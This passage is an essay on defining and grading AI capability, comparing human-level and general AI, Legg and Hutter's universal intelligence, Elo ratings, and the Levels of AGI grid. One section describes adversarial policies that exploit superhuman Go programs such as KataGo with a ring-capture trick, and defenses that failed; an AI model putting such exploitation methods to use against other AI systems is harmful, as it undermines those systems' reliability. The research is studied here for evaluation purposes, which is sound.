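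The quarrel also matters less to the human-level scheme than it first appears. In a later clarification, quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, LeCun said that he objects "to the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'." He doesn't object to "human level" itself, and years earlier, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he spoke of rat-level, cat-level and human-level intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he and Hassabis were both still discussing whether AI would reach the human level. Someone who sorts systems into weak and strong by that level, and never calls the strong ones general, could agree with everything LeCun said.

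### Tasks that no person can learn

Yampolskiy distinguished "human-level" AI from "general" AI in 2020. He imagines that a company unveils a human-level AI, and you ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize your phone number. It fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things either, so the machine is human-level, as claimed.

He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if a machine can learn a task that no human can. His possible examples of such tasks include recovering passwords from the sound of typing, estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice, and telling from a photograph of the retina whether a person smokes. To show that a task is beyond humans, he suggests estimating how fast people learn it and checking whether a lifetime of 120 years would be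 enough.

He also borrows an example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon fitted a baby with a device that scrambled their signals, always in the same random order, LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring depends on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the picture. A learning program that didn't rely on the order of its inputs would learn just as well with them scrambled.

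The conclusion follows mostly from the strict definition. Nothing that exists is general by this standard, and Yampolskiy accepts that AGI would then be the same as superintelligence. Anyone who uses AGI to mean competence across a wide range of tasks can agree with all his examples and still call people general.

His paper, again drawing on Chollet, makes the more damaging point that intelligence tests contain only tasks people can do, since there would be no point in giving people any others. The abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory come from patterns in how people's scores differ, so the theory could not have identified an ability that no person has. A machine could be extraordinarily good at something outside all ten categories of *A Definition of AGI*, and its score would not show it.

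### Seven definitions and their faults

Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a useful definition of AI's goal: it must be feasible, it must be consistent, so that anything that counts as general under it is general, and there must be a clear way to measure progress toward it. They find a fault in each of seven definitions. Their sources include Hassabis, Chollet, OpenAI's charter, *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and others, and a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that covers every computable environment. They also cite the Google DeepMind grading scheme from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023).

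| Credited to | What the system must do | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and others | Match a well-educated adult's versatility and skill | Not consistent |
| Morris and colleagues | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent |
| Hassabis | Do almost any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent |
| Chollet | Acquire new skills efficiently | Not consistent |
| Morris and colleagues | Combine broad generality with performance at human level or above | Not feasible |
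| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible |
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable |

The definition based on economically valuable work appears twice in the same words, but it is attributed to two different sources and criticized for two different faults. The definition is OpenAI's. Morris and colleagues quote it as one of nine existing definitions, credit it to OpenAI's charter, and criticize it for leaving out abilities without a clear economic value, such as artistic creativity.

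The other quotation attributed to Morris and colleagues is also doubtful, because the September 2025 revision of their paper doesn't contain it. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that it puts performance ahead of adaptation, but Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. Morris and colleagues also ask for a given standard on most cognitive tasks, not all of them, so "not feasible" is hard to defend.

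Four of the seven definitions fail because they use the word "general" for something that covers only human or valuable tasks, and a different name would fix that. Nilsson spoke of "strong" or "human-level" AI instead of AGI, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a name matters when a whole field takes its goal from it, and that copying humans is too small a goal. That may be good advice for choosing what to build, but how to grade what others have built is a separate question.

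### A replacement with "superhuman" in its name

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed alternative to AGI. An SAI system is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do," and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is judged by how quickly it learns new skills, so it doesn't need to have every skill already. Its proponents expect specialized systems to do this best and cite AlphaFold as a model. They argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry.

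SAI is also defined by comparison with humans, as its name suggests. A system that qualifies today may no longer qualify in 30 years, even if it hasn't changed, because people may have improved and raised the level it has to exceed. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize benchmarks that rely on human baselines, but they use a human baseline to decide what qualifies as SAI. Their definition therefore fails too if the arbitrariness argument defeats the older ones.

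The paper also leaves "useful" undefined, on the grounds that its argument doesn't depend on the definition of utility. But measuring adaptability does depend on it. A system might learn to predict protein shapes in a day and take a year to learn to do laundry, and nobody can say how adaptable it is without deciding how much each task matters. The paper is also inconsistent about which human tasks count, since its abstract requires SAI to exceed people only at "anything important" while its formal definition says any task.

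Speed of learning is the part worth keeping. An evaluator can count the examples or hours of practice a system needs to reach a fixed score without comparing it to people. LeCun has since emphasized the same thing. The Decoder reports that he ties intelligence to solving new problems without prior training, rather than to accumulated knowledge or learned skills.

### Relative in the way that "tall" is relative

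The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A man of 185 centimeters is tall in most company, but he would stop being tall if everyone else grew by 20 centimeters, even if his own height stayed the same. Calling him tall today still describes him in relation to other people, and it is useful because listeners know roughly how tall people are.

Many of those who classify AI seem to want a term that compares it with people. Burnell and colleagues chose their ten faculties as aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match, and wanted to help researchers communicate progress and policymakers govern it. Morris and colleagues grade systems by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which is critical of the term,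 lists a definition by Gary Marcus that asks for resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence." All of these are openly relative to people, so objecting that they are relative is objecting to what they were meant to do.

Height can be measured in centimeters, but "strong" has no agreed unit. A tailor who hears that a customer is tall will still take measurements, and a parent can tell whether a child has grown by comparing two heights, without knowing anyone else's. Someone told only that an AI system is strong can't work out what it can do and, if told that it has become strong, can't tell whether the system got better or people got worse.

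Whether a word for a machine's ability should be relative to human ability depends on the question being asked. Suppose a machine reads medical scans better than radiologists do, then sits unchanged in a cupboard for 30 years while radiologists improve and overtake it. A hospital deciding whom to rely on now has good reason to change its mind, so it needs a grade that compares the machine with current radiologists. An engineer who wants to know whether this year's machine is better than last year's needs a grade that doesn't depend on how well people perform.

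## Measuring strength without comparing systems to humans

For a few tasks, engineers can already grade a machine without comparing it to people, because someone has worked out the best possible answer. The clearest examples come from chess.

### Distance from perfect play

Programmers have solved every chess endgame with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. They begin with the positions where one side is checkmated, find the positions that lead there in one move, and work backward until they know whether each position is won, drawn or lost with perfect play by both sides. They store the results in a table that a program can consult for the best move. Some wins take more than 500 moves against the best defense.

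With such a table, an examiner can measure Magnus Carlsen or a program without comparing either to anyone. The examiner sets up 100 won positions, has the player finish each one against perfect defense, and counts the wins. A player who wins 85 falls 15 short of perfection, no matter how well anyone else plays. Computer scientists call this shortfall "regret," which Majumdar defines as the best possible agent's score on a task minus the tested agent's score. If scores run from 0 to 1, this player's regret is 0.15.

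The score still depends on which 100 positions the examiner picks. Almost any club player can win with a king and queen against a lone king, but many fail with a king, bishop and knight. Someone who always wins with the queen and never with the bishop and knight would score 90 on a test with 90 queen endings and 10 bishop-and-knight endings, but only 10 if the examiner reversed the numbers.

Nobody can calculate regret for most work. A full game of chess has too many possible positions to tabulate, and nobody knows what the best possible translation of a novel would look like. Even an examiner who knows a system's regret at chess endgames and at arithmetic can't combine the two into one grade without deciding how much each should count.

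### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a single score for any agent, whether a program or a person. It informally describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," then defines each part of that phrase mathematically.

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the tossing and paying out make up the environment, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Rewards let an examiner set a goal without using language, as a trainer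 does by giving a dog treats.

Legg and Hutter wanted the widest possible range of environments, so they included every one that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they could not give them all the same weight. They gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers but then gives 58, which examiners would mark wrong.

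The resulting score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent under test.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
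- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A few lines of code can print a trillion zeros, so that string has a low K, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of code halves it, so ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

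The formula does not refer to people. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns almost no reward outside chess, and chess itself has little weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. This learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter do not settle how high humans would score. Much of the brain is specialized for signals from the human senses, so people might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

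Deep Blue's low score agrees with the usual verdict that it was weak AI. But the ranking is an odd guide to usefulness, since probably no one would pay for the learner with the table.

### A toy example

Suppose only three environments exist, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 2, 5 and 10 bits long. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

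| Environment | Code length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.141** |

If we exchange the code lengths of A and C without changing either agent, the weight of A drops to about 0.001, and the specialist's score drops with it. The generalist still scores 0.141 because it does equally well everywhere. The specialist, which was comfortably ahead, is now far behind.

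Such an exchange is possible because the length of a program depends on its language. A programmer can describe a chess environment in a few bits if the language has a built-in command for chess, but otherwise has to spell out all the rules. The computer that runs the programs, and so determines the language, is called the reference machine.

The choice of machine matters in Legg and Hutter's formula because the code length is an exponent. The exchange in the example changed two lengths by eight bits each, which divided the specialist's score by 2⁸, or 256. For many other purposes the choice hardly matters. A programmer can always put a translator in front of a program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length, and a few extra bits are negligible in a program of a billion bits.

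### Rigging the reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change the ranking. They suggested using simple machines and expected the effect on highly intelligent systems to be minor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that the effect can be large.

Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with the left button and gives the maximum reward to an agent that starts with any other. They then pick a new reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, say 99.9%. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that presses the right button once and then goes idle scores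 at least 0.999.

A suitable choice of reference machine can also bring any agent that a computer can run, even one that never does anything, arbitrarily close to the top score. Although the 2007 paper had listed "objective" among the measure's virtues, Leike and Hutter call it "entirely subjective."

These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to decide this by how short a program one machine needs to simulate another, which failed because the equations have no solution. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out.

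Requiring short translators between machines might not exclude the rigged ones either. One of them makes AIXI follow a chosen routine unless the reward it expects from doing so falls below a low threshold. If the threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, this machine can run ordinary programs with a translator of about ten bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the routine, but that can be very short, as with "do nothing."

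Two everyday programming languages might rank two real systems the same way, but nothing guarantees it. Nobody can check this by calculating the scores, because no general method can find K. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and no method can always tell a program that will never finish from one that is just slow.

An examiner could still estimate the score by generating programs at random and testing the agent in the environments they describe. Legg and Hutter suggested this, and Legg and Veness worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Uncomputability is therefore a smaller problem than the choice of reference machine. People often estimate quantities they can't calculate exactly, but they need to know which quantity to estimate, and every reference machine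 defines a different one.

Simple environments may not deserve the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection seems justified, because simplicity may help people choose between explanations but is a poor guide to which tasks matter. One environment in the 2007 paper rewards an agent for alternating between two actions. It has a very short program and so counts heavily, whereas a realistic hospital simulation would need an enormous program and count for practically nothing.

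### Human level on the continuum

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses universal intelligence as a backdrop for discussing future systems. It treats intelligence as a continuum with three landmarks. The first is AGI, which roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks and is therefore strong AI in the capability sense. The second is superintelligence, which outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually everything people do. The third, at the far end, is "Universal AI," meaning AIXI, which no computer can run exactly.

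Genewein and colleagues reason that thresholds on a continuous scale don't need to be very precise. But nobody has worked out where the median person falls on the scale of universal intelligence, and the researchers say they don't use the score literally. They identify AGI by comparing it with people, then suppose that superintelligence would have a much higher universal intelligence. The mathematics supports the idea that systems could be far more intelligent than people, but it gives no reason to choose the median person as a reference point.

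They also concede that their labels depend on human performance, which rises as tools and education improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. To prevent this, Genewein and colleagues define the human side as tens of thousands of expert-level people working together on one problem for ten years, with the technology available in 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

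The date in that description fixes the human baseline. If examiners always compare a machine with people equipped as they were in 2010, its grade can't change while it sits switched off for 30 years. Dating the baseline is therefore enough to answer the complaint that grades in the human-level scheme move when people improve. Critics can still ask why anyone would draw the line at that level.

### Learning speed and starting knowledge

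Goldfeder and colleagues quote Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency." By this standard, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from the same experience, after allowing for what it knew at the start and how far the new tasks differ from those it has practiced.

Allowing for prior knowledge is essential, because developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. If the faster program's developers had built in a winning strategy for a nearly identical game, it hardly had to learn anything, so its speed doesn't show that it is the better learner.

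A fair comparison therefore needs a common starting point, and Chollet chose the knowledge people start with. He wanted a test of human-like intelligence that both people and machines could take, and people can't set aside their basic knowledge of the world. So he limited the knowledge it requires to things children grasp very early, such as basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and agents pursue goals. His ARC puzzles, which use grids of colored squares, are meant to require little else. He also thought that efficiency only makes sense over some range of tasks, and that the human range is the one we know how to test.

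Building a test around what small children know is different from grading machines against the average adult. Better schools would raise the adult average without changing what small children know, and an examiner can compare two machines on the puzzles without testing any people. The choice of knowledge still favors some machines over others. A system designed to find patterns in radio signals might learn very quickly in its own field but slowly on puzzles about objects, and a test built around knowledge useful for radio signals would favor it instead.

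### Grading the tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin by grading tasks instead of systems. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover fields of knowledge, and two record how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to read and complete it.

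A question can require a lot of one ability and none of another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 on a scale for understanding other minds and 0 on a scale for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To test a system, they give it the questions and plot how its success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. They define the system's ability as the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

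The model's ability of 4.3 is based on a test where it answered 62% of the questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would bring its average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. That figure also doesn't depend on how any person or other model did on the test. This is close to what critics of the human-level scheme want.

Rating abilities and task demands on the same scales also helps predict and explain failures. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues found that programs trained on these ratings predicted a model's success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than competing methods did.

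The ratings depend partly on human judgment. The researchers chose abilities they thought meaningful for both people and machines, drawing on human psychology, animal studies and AI. They then checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, all of them co-authors. Three of the five rated each of 900 items, and the group met to settle large differences. The agreed ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. The agreement is good, but Zhou and colleagues stress that there are no true levels to check against and that the human ratings are not a gold standard.

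The spacing of the levels depends even more on people. For the knowledge scales, the researchers had in mind the stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. From statistics on schooling, they estimated that roughly a tenth as many people could answer the questions at each step up, and they adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale. This gave the scales a common unit, which was how rare an ability is among people. If they had measured reasoning by the number of steps in a puzzle, for example, nobody could have said whether level 4 in reasoning was comparable to level 4 in chemistry.

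Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to replace this rule of thumb with proper estimates. They take results from school and reasoning tests and use language models to estimate what proportion *p* of the whole world's population could answer each question. The level is then

*L* = −log*ᴮ*(*p*)

where *B*, the base of the logarithm, is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2.

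This could bring back the original objection. If better schooling allowed one person in ten to answer the same question, a fresh calibration would move it to level 1, and a machine rated 2 might drop to 1 without having changed. Romero and colleagues defend the human reference by pointing out that scientists based the meter on the size of the Earth, and temperature scales on the freezing and boiling of water. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests keeping the marks fixed once they are set. Nobody lengthens the meter when a new survey finds that the Earth is slightly bigger than expected. People can likewise supply the marks on a scale without every later score depending on human performance.

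### The mix of tasks and the budget

Majumdar's definition of generality shows why no measure of general ability can avoid a choice of tasks. For a finite list of tasks, it comes to

generality = Σ *w*(τ) × Π(τ, *A*; *B*)

where τ is a task, *w*(τ) is its share of the mix, and Π(τ, *A*; *B*) is the score of agent *A* on that task within a resource budget *B*.

Whether a system counts as general depends on the mix of tasks. Any system that does well on one task and badly on another counts as general in a mix containing only the first task, but not in a mix containing only the second.

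Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its generality. This is too strong, because the size of the change needed depends on how far the system exceeds the standard. Suppose the standard allows a system to fail 5% of its tasks. A system that fails 1% still counts as general until tasks it can't do replace about 4% of the mix. For a system that fails 4.9%, replacing 0.2% is enough.

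Requiring good performance on every possible mix of tasks doesn't help, because the least favorable mix consists entirely of the system's worst task. The guaranteed score is therefore the score on that task, and adding one impossible task to the list would reduce every system's score to zero.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Majumdar about the budget. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but a grade of strength has to state the budget, because for someone choosing between machines, one that takes a month to do a task is not as strong as one that takes an hour.

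### Who chooses the weights

Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of scores on tasks, much like Majumdar's generality, with weights that come from code length. *A Definition of AGI* also uses a weighted sum, but it relies on people both to pick the abilities and to set full marks. An examiner can easily set marks without referring to people, by counting wins, errors or hours of practice instead. But the examiner must still decide how much each task should count, and weighting by code length replaces a choice about people with a choice of reference machine that is no less arbitrary and much harder to explain.

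Perhaps the most sensible weights would reflect what people want done. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of limiting universal intelligence to tasks of "current and future human interest." Such a measure would depend on human needs but not on human ability, so a machine's grade could fall only if people's needs changed. Superb handwriting recognition, for example, would add little to a machine's grade once nobody wrote by hand. An engineer could keep the grade steady by keeping the old weights, but it would then be a grade for work that nobody needed.

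## Narrow systems that surpass humans, and grading depth and breadth separately

One way to put off choosing weights is to stop adding the task scores together. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player but can do nothing else. Under the human-level scheme, it counts as weak, and so does a spam filter that misses half the spam. Grading depth and breadth separately shows that Stockfish has enormous depth in chess and almost no breadth.

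A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, yet most people would call it neither strong nor weak AI, because they don't think of it as AI. Morris and colleagues, whose levels of AGI grade performance and generality separately, put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI." Their other levels depend on how well a system performs compared with people, and by that standard a calculator belongs at the top, so any good reasons for leaving it out must be unrelated to its performance.

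### The room above the best human

Programs that play chess and Go are widely accepted as AI. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), programs have surpassed the best human players at both games and given experts new ideas about how to play. In one famous game, DeepMind's AlphaGo placed a stone in a position that went against centuries of conventional wisdom, and Go players have studied the move ever since.

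"Better than every human" leaves a great deal unsaid about such programs. Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ, then A's expected score in a game against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games A can expect about 91 points, for example from 82 wins and 18 draws.

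If the human champion has a rating of 2800 and two engines have ratings of 3200 and 3600, the first engine is expected to average 0.91 points a game against the champion, and the second is expected to average the same against the first. The second engine is as far ahead of the first as the first is ahead of the best human, but the label "superhuman at chess" applies equally to both.

Matches against people are also a poor way to tell such engines apart. Against the champion, the engine rated 3600 should average 0.990 points a game, and one rated 4000 should average 0.999. After a thousand games each, their totals would differ by only about nine points. A few dozen games against each other would probably show which was better.

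Testers therefore make engines play each other. In February 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that rates chess engines, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4103 in a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Its list covers 808,907 games among 562 programs. No people took part, so subtracting a grandmaster's rating from 4103 wouldn't show how far ahead Stockfish is. Elo ratings have meaning only as differences between players in the same pool, and adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any predicted result.

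A superhuman program may still be far from perfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines the gap between superhuman and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough for a solver to find the best move in any position. A program can win most of its games without playing perfectly, because its opponents don't always punish its mistakes.

The bar for "superhuman" is also higher in some games than in others. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that led all ten weekly standings of an online strategy game and clearly beat its two highest-rated human players. The comparison covered 14,616 players, which is a lot for a browser game. But people have studied chess for centuries, and thousands have played it professionally, so a program that beats everyone at chess has probably met a much higher standard.

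### Champions that fall for a trick

More strangely, superhuman Go programs can lose to an opponent that plays Go badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an opponent, which they called an adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes without learning to play Go well.

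The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

KataGo chooses a move by searching ahead, and it plays better when it searches more. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 search steps a move, it was much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo used 10 million steps a move, which would take over an hour even on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

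Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

Elo ratings can't represent these results. Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games should be rated about 620 points above the opponent, which puts the adversary well above KataGo. KataGo ranks above the professionals and the professionals above the amateurs, yet the amateurs beat the adversary.

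KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others, one that alternated nine rounds of attack and defense and one that used a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses worked well against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which had found another version of the ring. One adversary won 81% of its games after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. People can easily handle the variations once they know the basic idea.

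So whether KataGo is superhuman depends on how one defines the task. It is better than every human at beating opponents who try to play good Go, but not at beating opponents however they play, since Pelrine can beat it with a trick that an ordinary club player would not fall for. The second task has a good claim to be the real game, because exploiting an opponent's weakness is fair play.

### A task without a human competitor

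Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues rate it superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. But scientists normally measure the shape in a laboratory, for instance by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, or they run a program. They do not normally work out the position of every atom from the sequence by hand.

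This makes it hard to say who AlphaFold's human competitor is. It easily beats a scientist working by hand. It is also far quicker than a scientist with a laboratory, but researchers judge its accuracy against laboratory results, so they can hardly rate it more accurate than those. Reporting how far its predicted atoms are from their measured positions would be more informative than comparing it with a human.

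Humans cannot do some tasks at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that a future system might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and they reason that such a system would outperform all humans by definition. By that reasoning, a program that understood one whale call in fifty would get the same superhuman grade as one that understood every call, so a marine biologist could learn from the grade only that the program understood some calls.

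### Levels of AGI

The grading scheme that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 is the best-known attempt to improve on the division into weak and strong AI. They wanted a series of levels rather than a single threshold, much like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The scheme grades each system's performance and classes the system as either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

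| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
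| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better or worse on others. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple programming but only at the emerging level in most other abilities, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most," though they expect the share to be very high and probably less than 100%.

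The human-level scheme classed Stockfish, SHRDLU and the 2023 chatbots all as weak AI, an odd label for Stockfish. The grid classes Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI" and SHRDLU, which could only follow instructions about toy blocks, as "Emerging Narrow AI." It puts the 2023 chatbots in a different column from both.

The old boundary between weak and strong AI remains, but as one of several. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the closest match to most earlier definitions of AGI, which puts the boundary between Levels 1 and 2 of the general column. They place OpenAI's work-based definition at Level 4. People who disagree about whether strong AI has arrived may just have different levels in mind.

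The grid still compares systems with people, however, and percentiles show how many people a system beats but not by how much. The engines rated 3200 and 3600 would both be at Level 5, as would any better engine. The scheme would be useless to chess programmers, since every serious engine has the same grade.

At the top of the scale, the grade can depend on a single person. A program that beats everyone except the world champion is at Level 4, and it would move to Level 5 if the champion died. Perhaps this is why people disagree about AlphaGo. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 4, but Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues describe the same levels in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) and rate it superhuman at Go. Genewein and colleagues, two of whom helped write the original scheme, also call it superhuman.

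It is also unclear how much a rare but terrible mistake should count. Morris and colleagues kept DALL-E 2, an image generator, below Level 4 because of faults such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. They put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, at Level 5. But Wang and colleagues describe an attack by other researchers that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, at a setting where the replica probably played at least as well as a top-200 professional. By the standard applied to DALL-E 2, losing to a simple trick should count against a Go program.

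### Breadth by degrees

The two columns have drawn an objection of their own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, regard the grid as a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees, while the grid offers only "narrow" and "general." To forecast a system's effects on the world, they say, one needs to know how narrow or general it is. They propose six levels and place four systems on them:

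| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as several board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None |
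| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The extra levels are useful for classifying a system like Waymo's car, which has to recognize pedestrians, plan a route, obey traffic laws and balance speed against comfort. Morris and colleagues would class even a fully self-driving car as narrow, in the same column as AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can rate the car as broader than AlphaGo without calling it general.

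Their levels are still coarse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a web browser and other tools, gets the same level as ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish the two on separate scales for autonomy, goal complexity and a system's power to affect its surroundings.

They also reintroduce depth by using the word "mastery" for levels G.2 to G.4. ChatGPT-3.5 qualifies for "multiple task domain mastery," even though Morris and colleagues thought the 2023 ChatGPT was only about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on most tasks. It's unclear where a system belongs if it can attempt almost anything but does most of it badly. Humans are again the standard at the top levels, G.4 and G.5, which depend on how much of human cognition a system covers.

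Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) make a smaller change in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*. They add a "Broad" column between the other two for systems that outperform 90% of human experts in at least one specialty and are at least as good as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. A system moves up a stage when it is competent at about 20% of typical tasks. They based this figure on the 80/20 rule, reasoning that a fifth of all skills is enough for nearly four-fifths of everyday situations, but nobody has shown that this rule of thumb holds for skills.

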